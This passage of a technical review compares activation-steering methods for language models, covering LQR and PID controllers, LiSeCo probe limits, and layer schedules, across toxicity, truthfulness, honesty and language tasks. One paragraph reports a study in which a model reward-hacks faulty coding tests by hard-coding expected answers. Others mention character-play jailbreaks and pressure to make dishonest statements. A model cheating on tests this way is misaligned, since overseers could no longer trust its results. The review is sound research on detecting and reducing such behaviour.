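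It makes sense to correct only one direction because the perpendicular deviations include most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. A controller that removed them would push every prompt towards the same average state. The same proof works with the matrix Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ, provided the reference trajectory lies on the setpoints, but the deviations are then less likely to shrink. The setpoint condition is also restrictive, because if undesired prompts average zero along vₖ, the reference meets it only when λ = 1, and the researchers often steered with larger values.

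### Toxicity, with and without the Jacobians

Replacing LQR with a simpler controller while keeping the setpoints can show what the Jacobians contribute. Skifstad and colleagues did this with Setpoint-PID, a PID controller that corrects the same live error at each layer without a model of the network. They ran both methods five times on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used another model, Mistral 7B, to measure the perplexity of the results.

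| Model | Toxic: unsteered | Toxic: Setpoint-PID | Toxic: Activation-LQR | Perplexity: unsteered | Perplexity: Setpoint-PID | Perplexity: Activation-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.89 | 191.95 | 11.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 375.94 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
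| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% | 0.20% | 0.14% | 8.32 | 8.77 | 9.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 8.17 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.86 | 8.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 6.66 | 7.89 |

Activation-LQR reduced toxicity on every model, by factors ranging from five on Llama-3.1-70B to about 100 on Llama-3.2-1B. The largest factors are imprecise because 0.04% is only two texts in 5,000. Steering also cut Llama-3-8B's share of toxic outputs from 7.18% to 0.24% on a second collection of toxic comments, which had not been used to compute the steering vectors.

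Activation-LQR damaged fluency most in small models. Perplexity rose by over a third on Gemma-2-2B and more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B, but rose by only about 3% on the two largest models. On Gemma-2-2B it reached 12.26, the highest of any steering method tested on that model. Mean-AcT left 0.50% of that model's texts toxic, compared with 0.18% for Activation-LQR, but its perplexity was 8.70, slightly lower than without steering. These figures don't show which method reduces toxicity more at equal perplexity. It is also unclear how the researchers chose the settings they report, because they describe perplexity in one place as a check they did not tune for and in another as a limit on which results qualified.

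Setpoint-PID, which uses no Jacobians, lowered the share of toxic texts to 0.60% on Qwen-2.5-14B. The PID Steering of Nguyen and colleagues had failed to reduce toxicity on that model in the same tests, so live measurement and adjustable setpoints may account for much of the improvement over PID Steering. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the two setpoint methods had nearly the same toxicity and perplexity.

The appendix compares Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR more closely, using only highly toxic prompts and several values of λ. For λ up to 1.5, Setpoint-PID's text was always less toxic. At λ = 2, its text became incoherent on most models, while Activation-LQR's usually remained varied even at 2.5. But equal values of λ don't mean equal intervention, because LQR stops short of its setpoint by design and so needs a higher one to achieve the same effect.

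Comparing Activation-LQR and Setpoint-PID at similar toxicity is fairer. At low toxicity, Activation-LQR did better on four of the six models, and Setpoint-PID did better on the two Gemma models. On Llama-3-8B, 1.3% of Activation-LQR's texts were toxic and 55% of their word pairs were distinct, compared with 2.7% and 54% for Setpoint-PID. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 1.0% and 56% for Activation-LQR and 0.4% and 58% for Setpoint-PID. Distinct word pairs are an imperfect measure because gibberish can be varied. In the main test, for example, Setpoint-PID's text from Qwen-2.5-3B had more distinct word pairs than the unsteered text, but its perplexity was 376.

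Planning with Jacobians probably helps on most models, particularly when the controller steers strongly. Skifstad and colleagues similarly argue that a simple controller can reach a modest setpoint without damaging the text, and that careful planning helps only when the setpoint is extreme.

Both methods slow the model down. On one graphics card, Llama-3-8B produced 47 tokens per second without steering, 34 with Activation-LQR and 35 with Setpoint-PID. Since Setpoint-PID is simpler but almost as slow, most of the delay must come from something other than LQR's large matrices.

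### Truthfulness and arbitrary concepts

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Skifstad and colleagues multiplied the share of answers that one judge model rated as true by the share that another rated as informative, so a model can't get a high score by refusing to answer. To check for side effects, they also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

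| Model | TruthfulQA: unsteered | TruthfulQA: Setpoint-PID | TruthfulQA: Activation-LQR | MMLU: unsteered | MMLU: Setpoint-PID | MMLU: Activation-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 |

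The gains are large, and the researchers achieved them with the LQR penalties they had already chosen for toxicity. But both Qwen models lost about seven points on MMLU, a serious side effect for a method meant to make answers more accurate. ODESteer, a competing method based on differential equations, raised Qwen-2.5-14B to 71.6 on TruthfulQA while the model's MMLU score stayed at 78.1. Activation-LQR scored 4.7 points higher than ODESteer on TruthfulQA but 6.4 points lower on MMLU.

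Part of the gain may also be specific to the test. The steering vectors came from true and false answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which contains the same questions as the version used for testing. They could therefore partly encode which misconceptions to avoid, as well as truthfulness in general.

In a third experiment, the researchers used the setpoint to adjust how often models wrote about arbitrary topics. They had models continue "Once upon a time" 500 times and asked another model whether each text involved the chosen concept. When they steered towards football and church together, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of texts about football from 14% to 90% and the share about church from 2% to 62%. At λ = 1 the shares were 61% and 18%, so the same setting has quite different effects on different concepts.

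Reaching a setpoint also doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the concept it is named after. The paper prints five texts that Llama-3-8B wrote under steering towards football alone. Four are about Australian rules football and the fifth is about Australian rugby league. The steering vector evidently represents something narrower than football, and a better controller would just steer the model towards that narrower concept more accurately.

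### The untested choice to steer every layer

Skifstad and colleagues steer the last token at every layer and rely on two papers for this choice. The main experiments in the first, by Nguyen and colleagues, compare methods and controller gains rather than numbers of layers. The second, *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025), mainly contributes a better steering direction and a rule for deciding when and how much to steer. Its method leaves the model unchanged when no correction is likely to help.

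The paper's appendix varies λ and the LQR penalties, but never the number of steered layers. The paper also doesn't list the layers at which the competing methods acted, saying only that simple additive steering uses "select layers". When Activation-LQR beats Activation Addition, the cause could be the number of layers, the live measurement, the redirected vectors or a stronger push. Comparing Activation-LQR with Setpoint-PID doesn't separate these causes either, because the two methods differ only in how they calculate the pushes.

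A controller that can steer at more layers can always apply a push of zero at the additional ones, so its lowest LQR cost can never be higher. A penalty on errors at intermediate layers favours many layers even more, because it rewards holding the concept at its setpoint throughout the network. LQR's cost therefore can't show whether steering at more layers improves the text, which has to be measured directly.

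The experiment would be easy to run, because setting the penalty R extremely high at all layers but one makes the Riccati recursion produce the best controller for that layer alone. One could repeat this for each layer, retune λ, and compare toxicity with that of steering at every layer, at equal perplexity.

### Video and robot models

Two later studies extend the method to much larger states. In the video generator Wan 2.1, a state has about 88 million numbers, and a single Jacobian would fill over 30 million gigabytes. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compresses the Jacobian to 64 dimensions taken from contrasting prompts. The controller reduced the share of videos with prohibited content from 36.9% to 14.6% on Wan and from 31.5% to 12.2% on HunyuanVideo. Its videos resembled the originals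 less than those of competing methods did, which is partly unavoidable when removing content. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) steers models that predict both future images and a robot's actions. It also compares the input directions of the compressed Jacobians, which the earlier similarity score had left out, and finds considerable overlap between prompts. On the model Cosmos-Policy, with the camera moved, LQR raised the success rate from 46% to 59%, while adding a fixed vector achieved 49%. With noisy camera images, the fixed vector did better, raising success from 27% to 67%, against 59% for LQR. The activations of another model, LingBot-VA, did not clearly separate clean from disturbed inputs, and feedback was most useful there for limiting the harm done by a poor steering direction.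 Under noise, LQR lowered that model's success rate only from 59% to 56%, while the fixed vector lowered it to 38%.

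## Keeping a probe score within limits: LiSeCo and the choice of output language

At each steered layer, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) measures a concept and makes the smallest change that brings the measurement into an allowed range. If the measurement is already in that range, LiSeCo changes nothing, whereas Activation-LQR pulls every state towards its setpoint, even one that was already harmless. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) tested LiSeCo on toxicity, sentiment and switching from English to Spanish.

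### The probe and the smallest correction

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates whether a concept is present from a network's activations. It computes a weighted sum, wᵀx, of the numbers in the residual stream and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights w to make the probabilities match the labels of example texts. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained one probe per layer on the activations at the last token of each text. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language.

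Suppose the probability of toxicity may not exceed p. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so this is the same as requiring

wᵀx ≤ τ, where τ = ln(p/(1 − p))

The states that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface perpendicular to w. If x lies outside it, the addition θ has to lower the weighted sum by wᵀx − τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θ can change the sum by at most ‖w‖‖θ‖, so its length must be at least (wᵀx − τ)/‖w‖. An addition of exactly that length is enough only if it points directly against w:

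θ = −(wᵀx − τ)w / ‖w‖²

This projects x onto the half-space, moving it to the nearest point there. For example, let w = (3, 4) and p = 0.5, so that τ = 0. The state (1, 0.5) has a weighted sum of 5 and a toxicity probability of 0.993. LiSeCo adds −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which gives (0.4, −0.3), with a weighted sum of 0. The state (−1, 0.5) has a weighted sum of −1, so LiSeCo does not change it.

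A stricter limit requires a longer push from the same starting state:

| Highest probability allowed | τ | Length of the push from (1, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.005 | −5.3 | 2.06 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −11.5 | 3.30 |
| 10⁻⁸ | −18.4 | 4.68 |

Below about 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the limit adds roughly the same length to the push. A limit of 10⁻⁸ is therefore better understood as a strong push than as near-certainty about the text.

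A lower limit works the same way in the opposite direction. If the two limits are equal, they become a setpoint, and the formula gives the correction that Skifstad and colleagues prove is the smallest. LiSeCo is closed-loop because the push depends on the current activation, so *When control meets large language models* classifies it as state feedback.

Cheng and Amo Alonso start from the harder problem of keeping the score within limits at all steered layers with the least total intervention energy. Solving it would require planning through the nonlinear layers, so they solve each layer separately. This is fast but can use more energy than necessary. Suppose the score may not exceed 1 at either of two layers, and the network multiplies it by 4 in between. If the score is 1 at the first layer, LiSeCo does nothing there and then has to remove 3 from the resulting 4, which takes 9 units of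 energy (the square of the push). A push of −0.71 at the first layer would have left only 0.18 to remove at the second, for a total of 0.53 units.

### What LiSeCo guarantees

LiSeCo guarantees that the probe's score is within the limits immediately after the correction at each steered layer. This follows from the algebra and needs no assumption about the network. Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed it on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B for narrow probability ranges, which mainly shows that they implemented the method correctly.

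The next layer can move the score out of range again, and LiSeCo corrects this only if it steers at that layer too. Keeping the probe's score in range also doesn't guarantee that the text's score will be in range. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that this guarantee would hold if the two scores were equal for every possible activation, but that condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and they acknowledge that it rarely holds in practice.

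In the LiSeCo experiments, stricter limits led to fewer toxic and negative texts, but even the strictest didn't eliminate them. Steering the output into Spanish worked better, though on Gemma the results depended heavily on the kind of text. The average probability that Gemma's output was Spanish, according to a separate classifier, was 0.91 on text like the probes' training data, 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on code. For Llama and Mistral, it never fell below 0.88. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. A probe trained only to tell English from Spanish may well classify those languages as Spanish, in which case LiSeCo's guarantee held even though the model wrote in the wrong language.

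### LiSeCo at one layer and at several

Cheng and Amo Alonso also varied which layers LiSeCo steers. Each cell gives the average probability that the text is Spanish, followed by the text's perplexity.

| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 0.44 / 10.6 | 0.46 / 10.2 | 0.47 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.78 / 9.0 | 0.46 / 11.1 | 0.57 / 8.6 |
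| Last only | 0.40 / 8.6 | 0.45 / 10.6 | 0.42 / 7.8 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.80 / 14.1 | 0.46 / 10.7 | 0.76 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.99 / 11.0 | 0.92 / 10.6 | 0.99 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.99 / 21.5 | 0.96 / 10.4 | 0.98 / 41.8 |

Half of the prompts in the language test set were already Spanish, so values around 0.45 probably mean that steering did almost nothing. On every model, steering from layer 8 onwards clearly worked better than steering at any of the three single layers. Also steering the early layers nearly doubled perplexity on Llama and more than tripled it on Mistral, without producing more Spanish.

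This is good evidence for steering several layers, because the rule and the source of the directions stay the same. But the researchers tried only three single layers, and two of them, the first and the last, are unpromising places to steer. Another middle layer or a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap. Steering more layers can also increase the total steering strength, and only tests that hold it fixed can rule this out as the explanation. Cheng and Amo Alonso write that several layers always worked better than one, but on Gemma, steering all the layers before layer 8 was no better than steering the first or middle layer alone.

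### The target-language study

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) compared LiSeCo with difference-in-means steering on eight models: Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-3 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-3 1B, EuroLLM 9B, BLOOM 7.1B and Tiny-Aya-Base. Each model read a story in English, Spanish, Hindi or Chinese and wrote the final sentence while the researchers steered it towards one of the other three languages. The prompt contained no instruction to switch languages. This gave 12 language pairs, each with 1,512 held-out stories.

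The study measures three outcomes. Language adherence means that a classifier identifies the sentence as the target language. Linguistic coherence requires the sentence's log-perplexity to be at most two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language. The researchers measured log-perplexity with a simple model based on short word sequences, because neural models tend to score repetitive text too favorably. Semantic coherence requires the sentence to be closer in meaning to the story's plausible ending than to an implausible one. This test is lenient, since a sentence unrelated to either ending would pass about half the time. The main score is the share of sentences that meet all three criteria.

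To choose settings, Michaelov and colleagues first tested both methods on Llama 3.2 1B, at single layers and at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last. Difference-in-means steering worked best at one layer in the final third of the network, with a strength of 1, which adds the full difference between the two languages' averages. LiSeCo worked best when it steered all or most layers with a very strict limit. Cheng and Amo Alonso had advised leaving out the early layers because including them raised perplexity. Michaelov and colleagues score fluency as pass or fail, so their main score may not reflect moderate damage to fluency.

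In the main experiment, LiSeCo steered every layer, while difference-in-means steered only the best layer for each model. LiSeCo did better on five models (BLOOM, both Llamas, Qwen-2.5 and Tiny-Aya), difference-in-means did better on EuroLLM and Gemma-3, and there was no clear difference on Qwen-3. Results varied by language. On EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked only when the target was English or when switching from English to Spanish. Difference-in-means was better at producing Hindi on Qwen-3, but LiSeCo was better at it on the Llama models.

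LiSeCo needed less tuning. With a single limit of 10⁻⁸ for all models, it did better than difference-in-means steering on five of the eight, even though the researchers had chosen the layer for difference-in-means separately for each model. But they kept the strength of difference-in-means steering at 1 for every model, a value they had chosen on a model with a billion parameters. For LiSeCo, 10⁻⁸ was the strictest limit they tried and the best one for most models, so a stricter limit might have worked better. Either method could therefore have more to gain from tuning.

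### Rule, direction and number of layers

The main experiment can't show whether steering more layers helped, because the two methods also differ in how much they add and in which direction. LiSeCo adds only enough to bring the probe score within its limits, along the probe's weights, while the other method adds a fixed amount along the difference in means.

These directions can be far apart. Suppose the Spanish and English averages differ by (2, 2), but the second number varies much more from sentence to sentence than the first. A probe then relies mostly on the first number, so its direction may be close to (1, 0). If the second number determines the output language, a push along (1, 0) changes the probe's score but not the language. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that their probes sometimes found directions that distinguish two languages without controlling which one the model writes.

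*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compared difference-in-means directions with probe directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same fixed-addition rule for both. On a 0–100 scale that combines correct language with relevance, difference-in-means directions averaged 84.5 across 32 languages and probe directions averaged 48.6. If this also holds for the models in the target-language study, LiSeCo won on five of them despite using a probe direction. It may not hold, because the *CLaS-Bench* probes separated each language from many others rather than from just one. Even very similar directions can give different results. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) limited activations along two such directions, both related to a model's persona, and one was worse at blocking jailbreaks that have the model play a character.

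The preliminary tests on Llama 3.2 1B included single-layer LiSeCo and multi-layer difference-in-means steering, the two combinations that could separate the effect of the steering rule from the effect of the number of layers. Averaged over all settings, both did substantially worse than multi-layer LiSeCo and single-layer difference-in-means steering, so the researchers dropped them. On this evidence, steering more layers helped LiSeCo and hurt difference-in-means steering.

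The test put multi-layer difference-in-means steering at a disadvantage, though, because vectors estimated from unsteered runs can overshoot when many layers add them. Even at the lowest strength tried, 0.5, steering all 16 layers could move the state about eight times as far as intended. LiSeCo avoids this because it measures the effect of earlier pushes at each layer. A fairer test would use much lower strengths, or estimate the vectors one layer at a time, as Mean-AcT does. Single-layer LiSeCo may have steered too weakly, because the preliminary tests didn't go beyond a limit of 10⁻⁵.

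### Limits compared with setpoints

Acting only on violation is a separate choice from measuring the state. The following table shows what three rules do to four scores when high scores are undesirable:

| Score before | With an upper limit of 3 | With a setpoint of 3 | With a constant push of −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
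| Total energy | 20 | 37 | 36 |

The limit uses the least energy and preserves the difference between the two lowest scores. The setpoint raises both, and the constant push lowers scores that were already acceptable while leaving the highest one above 3. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that LiSeCo left toxicity and perplexity roughly unchanged on prompts that the models would have continued harmlessly without it. Activation Addition and prompting made the text less natural, as did Linear-AcT to a lesser extent.

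A limit also has the drawback of leaving corrected states at the edge of the allowed range, where a slight change in the next layer can take them out again. A setpoint well inside the range leaves a margin. So does a stricter limit, but fewer states satisfy it. With a limit of 10⁻⁸, the weighted sum must be −18.4 or lower, and even ordinary text in the target language may not reach that. LiSeCo would then push nearly every state to the same value, as a setpoint controller does. Its success in the target-language study may therefore come more from measuring the state than from acting only when the limit is violated.

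In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared a limit with a constant push along the same direction, at one layer of Qwen3.5-27B. They gave the model programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They ran each setting 60 times. Without steering, the model cheated in 27% of runs. A loose limit reduced this to 10%, and stricter limits reduced it to zero. The weakest constant push reduced it to 3%, and stronger pushes reduced it to zero.

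On the original versions of the tasks, the model solved 75% without steering, 72% to 77% with limits and 70% to 77% with constant pushes. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. Limits had no measurable benefit here, although they should disturb the model less because they act only when violated, which leaves many tokens alone. When Meek and colleagues steered towards thoughts of a written rule against cheating, the strictest lower limit they tried left the cheating rate at 10%, compared with 3% for a constant push.

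## Experiments that compare one layer with many

Adding a steering vector at ten layers instead of one, with the same coefficient each time, puts ten times as much into the residual stream. If steering ten layers then has a larger effect, the reason may be the larger total rather than the number of layers, and a higher coefficient at one layer might have worked just as well. Likewise, if steering ten layers makes the text incoherent, smaller coefficients at the same ten layers might not.

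A fair test can fix the total push and vary only how it is divided among layers. But the total can be measured as the sum of the pushes' sizes or as intervention energy, the sum of their squared sizes. Ten pushes of size 1 have the same total size as a single push of 10, but the same energy as a single push of about 3.2, so a test that equalizes one total leaves the other unequal. Alternatively, researchers can tune each method separately and compare the effects at equal fluency, which avoids choosing a total but requires a good measure of fluency.

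### A bell curve over the layers

The most direct test of how to share out a fixed total comes from Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They steer all layers, with strengths that follow a Gaussian, or bell curve. The strength at layer k is

aₖ = exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the layer at the centre and σ sets the width. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets a strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, layers 8 and 24 get 0.14, and the first and last layers get almost nothing. The steering directions come from pairs of prompts designed to produce honest and dishonest answers. At each layer, the researchers subtract one activation from the other and use the first principal component of these differences.

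They measured honesty with the MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which has over 1,500 examples. A neutral question first establishes what the model believes. Another prompt then pressures the model to contradict this belief, for example by asking it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure agrees with its belief, even if the belief is wrong.

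The researchers tested seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used a quarter of the benchmark to choose the centre and width of the Gaussian, and the layer and strength for single-layer steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Gaussian schedule raised the honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0, also beating the single layer. The scores for three other models were:

| Model | Unsteered | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
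| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the Gaussian schedule beat both single-layer steering and no steering on six of the seven models, but according to the conclusion, it beat single-layer steering on five. It clearly failed on Mistral-7B, where single-layer steering scored almost eight points higher.

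On both Qwen models, single-layer steering did worse than no steering, even though the researchers searched for the best layer and strength. Either their search included no single-layer setting that helped, or the improvements on the tuning questions did not carry over to the other questions. The drops are only about 2.5 points, so chance may explain part of them. A wider search might have found a better single layer for these models.

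The comparison with a single layer also leaves the total push unequal, so the Gaussian schedule may have done better partly because it pushed more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single-layer setting was a strength of 2 at layer 10. In a Gaussian schedule with a peak of 1 and a width of σ layers, the strengths add up to about 2.5σ and their squares to about 1.8σ. The sum of the strengths is therefore larger than in the single-layer setting for any width above 0.8 layers, and the sum of their squares is also larger for any width above about 2.3 layers.

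A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did fix the total steering strength. It compared the Gaussian with three other ways of dividing it among layers: random strengths, equal strengths at all layers, and equal strengths within a band around the best single layer (a "box"). The Gaussian gave the highest honesty on both models. This is good evidence that the distribution over layers matters, and it fits the energy result in GPT-2, where concentrating steering on high-gain layers also beat uniform steering.

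Góral and colleagues are less clear about which total they held fixed, because they call it an energy budget in one place and a total norm in another. In a 32-layer model, a Gaussian schedule with σ = 4 has an energy of 7.1, while a uniform schedule with the same summed strength has 3.1. If they fixed the summed strength, the Gaussian had an advantage in energy. They also took the budget from the Gaussian schedule, and a different budget might have suited the other schedules better.

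The equal-budget experiment supports concentrating the push on some layers over spreading it evenly. It doesn't show that steering many layers is better than steering one, because it did not test steering at a single layer. The researchers also measured only honesty, and the schedules may differ in how much they damage the text.

### Adding ordinary vectors at more layers

Vectors at different layers may also interfere with each other. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why simply steering at more layers often fails, and that the directions must be compatible from layer to layer.

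CircuitSteer uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, represents one concept. The method examines four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It links a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. It keeps up to 30 links that are more common on prompts with the target behaviour than on contrasting ones. The steering vector at each layer is the average of the directions in these links, and a single coefficient sets the strength at all layers.

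A similarity of 0.1 is a lenient requirement, since two directions 84 degrees apart meet it. It still excludes most random pairs, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

To find out whether the benefit came from alignment or just from steering more layers, the researchers compared CircuitSteer with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) at the same layers. On Gemma, with a coefficient of −3, they got these results:

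| Layers steered | Toxicity reduction: CircuitSteer | Toxicity reduction: CAA | Perplexity relative to unsteered: CircuitSteer | Perplexity relative to unsteered: CAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.101 | 0.84 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.97 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.92 | 6.37 |

Adding layers to CAA did not reduce toxicity further, and perplexity rose to more than six times its normal value. With CircuitSteer, each extra layer reduced toxicity further and perplexity stayed near normal. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that adding layers helps only when their directions are aligned.

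CAA reduced toxicity by the same amount, to three decimal places, whether it steered one layer or four. On Llama the reduction was also constant, at 0.100. This suggests the simpler explanation that steering one layer already removed almost all the toxicity, and steering more could only damage the text. Since the coefficient stayed at −3, steering four layers added about four times the dose of steering one. A weaker push at each of the four layers might have removed as much toxicity with less damage.

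A second test varied the coefficient in whole steps from −4 to 2, with CAA at the same four layers of Gemma. The researchers accepted results with a perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times the unsteered value. CAA achieved a larger reduction in toxicity than CircuitSteer (0.232 against 0.113), but it stayed within the perplexity limits at only two of the seven coefficients, one of which was zero (no steering), while CircuitSteer stayed within them at all seven. On sycophancy, CAA fell outside the limits at every nonzero coefficient, while CircuitSteer achieved a reduction of 0.057.

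Testing only whole-number coefficients may have put CAA at a disadvantage. Averaging directions that are far apart produces a short vector, whereas a difference in means usually keeps its full length. If the CAA vectors were five times as long as CircuitSteer's, a coefficient of −1 with CAA would steer as strongly as −5 with CircuitSteer. Smaller steps could have shown whether CAA works at lower strengths.

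The paper's main results contain a fairer comparison for ordinary vectors. Here the researchers applied CAA at one layer or at the last three, and chose the best coefficient for each within the same perplexity limits. Five combinations of model and task gave usable results for both versions:

| Model and task | One layer | Last three layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.022 | 0.070 |
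| Gemma-2-2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 |

Steering three layers did better in four of the five tests. Each test used only 50 target prompts, though, and the effect varied widely between prompts, so each figure has a random error of around 0.03. None of the differences is convincing alone, but together they give some support to steering several layers. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, multi-layer CAA reduced toxicity about twice as much as single-layer CAA at every coefficient tested. Both versions used the same coefficient, so the larger total dose in the multi-layer version could explain the whole difference.

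The researchers also removed parts of CircuitSteer to see which ones mattered. Without the alignment condition, it did slightly better on toxicity in Gemma (0.088 against 0.075) and somewhat worse on both tasks in Llama. On sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method stayed within the perplexity limits. In Llama, steering one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128), with lower relative perplexity (1.04 against 1.49). The alignment condition seems to help on some tasks, but neither it nor the number of layers explains all the results.

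### Vectors from trained adapters

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared one layer with all layers using vectors that they derived from fine-tuning. They first trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, to make a model write in a certain style. Let s be the strength of an adapter, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The state at layer k is then approximately

hₖ(s) ≈ hₖ(0) + s · (derivative of hₖ with respect to s, at s = 0)

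The derivative is a direction in the residual stream, and its average over many prompts serves as the steering vector. The approximation is good if the state changes almost linearly with the adapter's strength and the derivative is similar across prompts. The researchers also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that penalizes the errors that arise when either condition fails.

They trained adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, ornate language. They then steered towards each style alone and towards every combination, and used classifiers to check whether each requested style appeared. With HeRD-Merging, the average success rates were:

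| Model | Steering at one layer | Steering at all layers | Using the adapters themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |

All-layer steering helped considerably on Qwen, slightly on Gemma and not at all on Mistral. Gemma's small average gain combines a rise in ornate language, from 35.4% to 45.6%, with slight declines in the other two styles. On Mistral, analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%, even though the adapters produced them 76% of the time. Mistral was therefore able to write in this style, but adding the vectors at all layers did not reproduce the effect of the adapters' weights.

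These results don't isolate the effect of the number of layers. The vectors for all-layer steering came from adapters trained at all layers, and those for single-layer steering came from adapters trained at one layer, so the directions differed too. Kunda and colleagues also didn't hold the total steering strength constant, so all-layer steering may have been at a better strength for Qwen and too strong for Mistral.

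They measured how evenly the steering energy was spread across layers. The effective number of layers is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each layer's share of the total energy. Four layers with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one layer has half the energy and five others have a tenth each, the effective number is only 3.3. The average was 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. All-layer steering thus worked best where the energy was concentrated in a few layers, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

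### The case for one layer

The strongest results for single-layer steering come from training vectors instead of calculating them from contrasting prompts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) started with a vector of zeros at one layer, froze the rest of the model, and trained the vector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the trained vectors on six sets of problems.

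Vectors at many different depths recovered a substantial part of the improvement that full fine-tuning brings. No single layer matched a set of vectors trained jointly at all layers when the model sampled the next token at random according to the probabilities, but several did when it always took the most likely token. The researchers infer that a vector at one layer can favour the right tokens but leaves too much probability on others, which leads to mistakes only when the model samples.

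The layers were also partly interchangeable. In Qwen, steering vectors at every layer except the last shifted the final state in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Steering several of these layers therefore adds little to the range of final states the model can reach.

The vector at Qwen's last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding this word to the prompt, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A single layer may therefore have done well because much of the task was easy to steer. Behaviours that need different changes at different points in the text may be harder to produce with one fixed vector.

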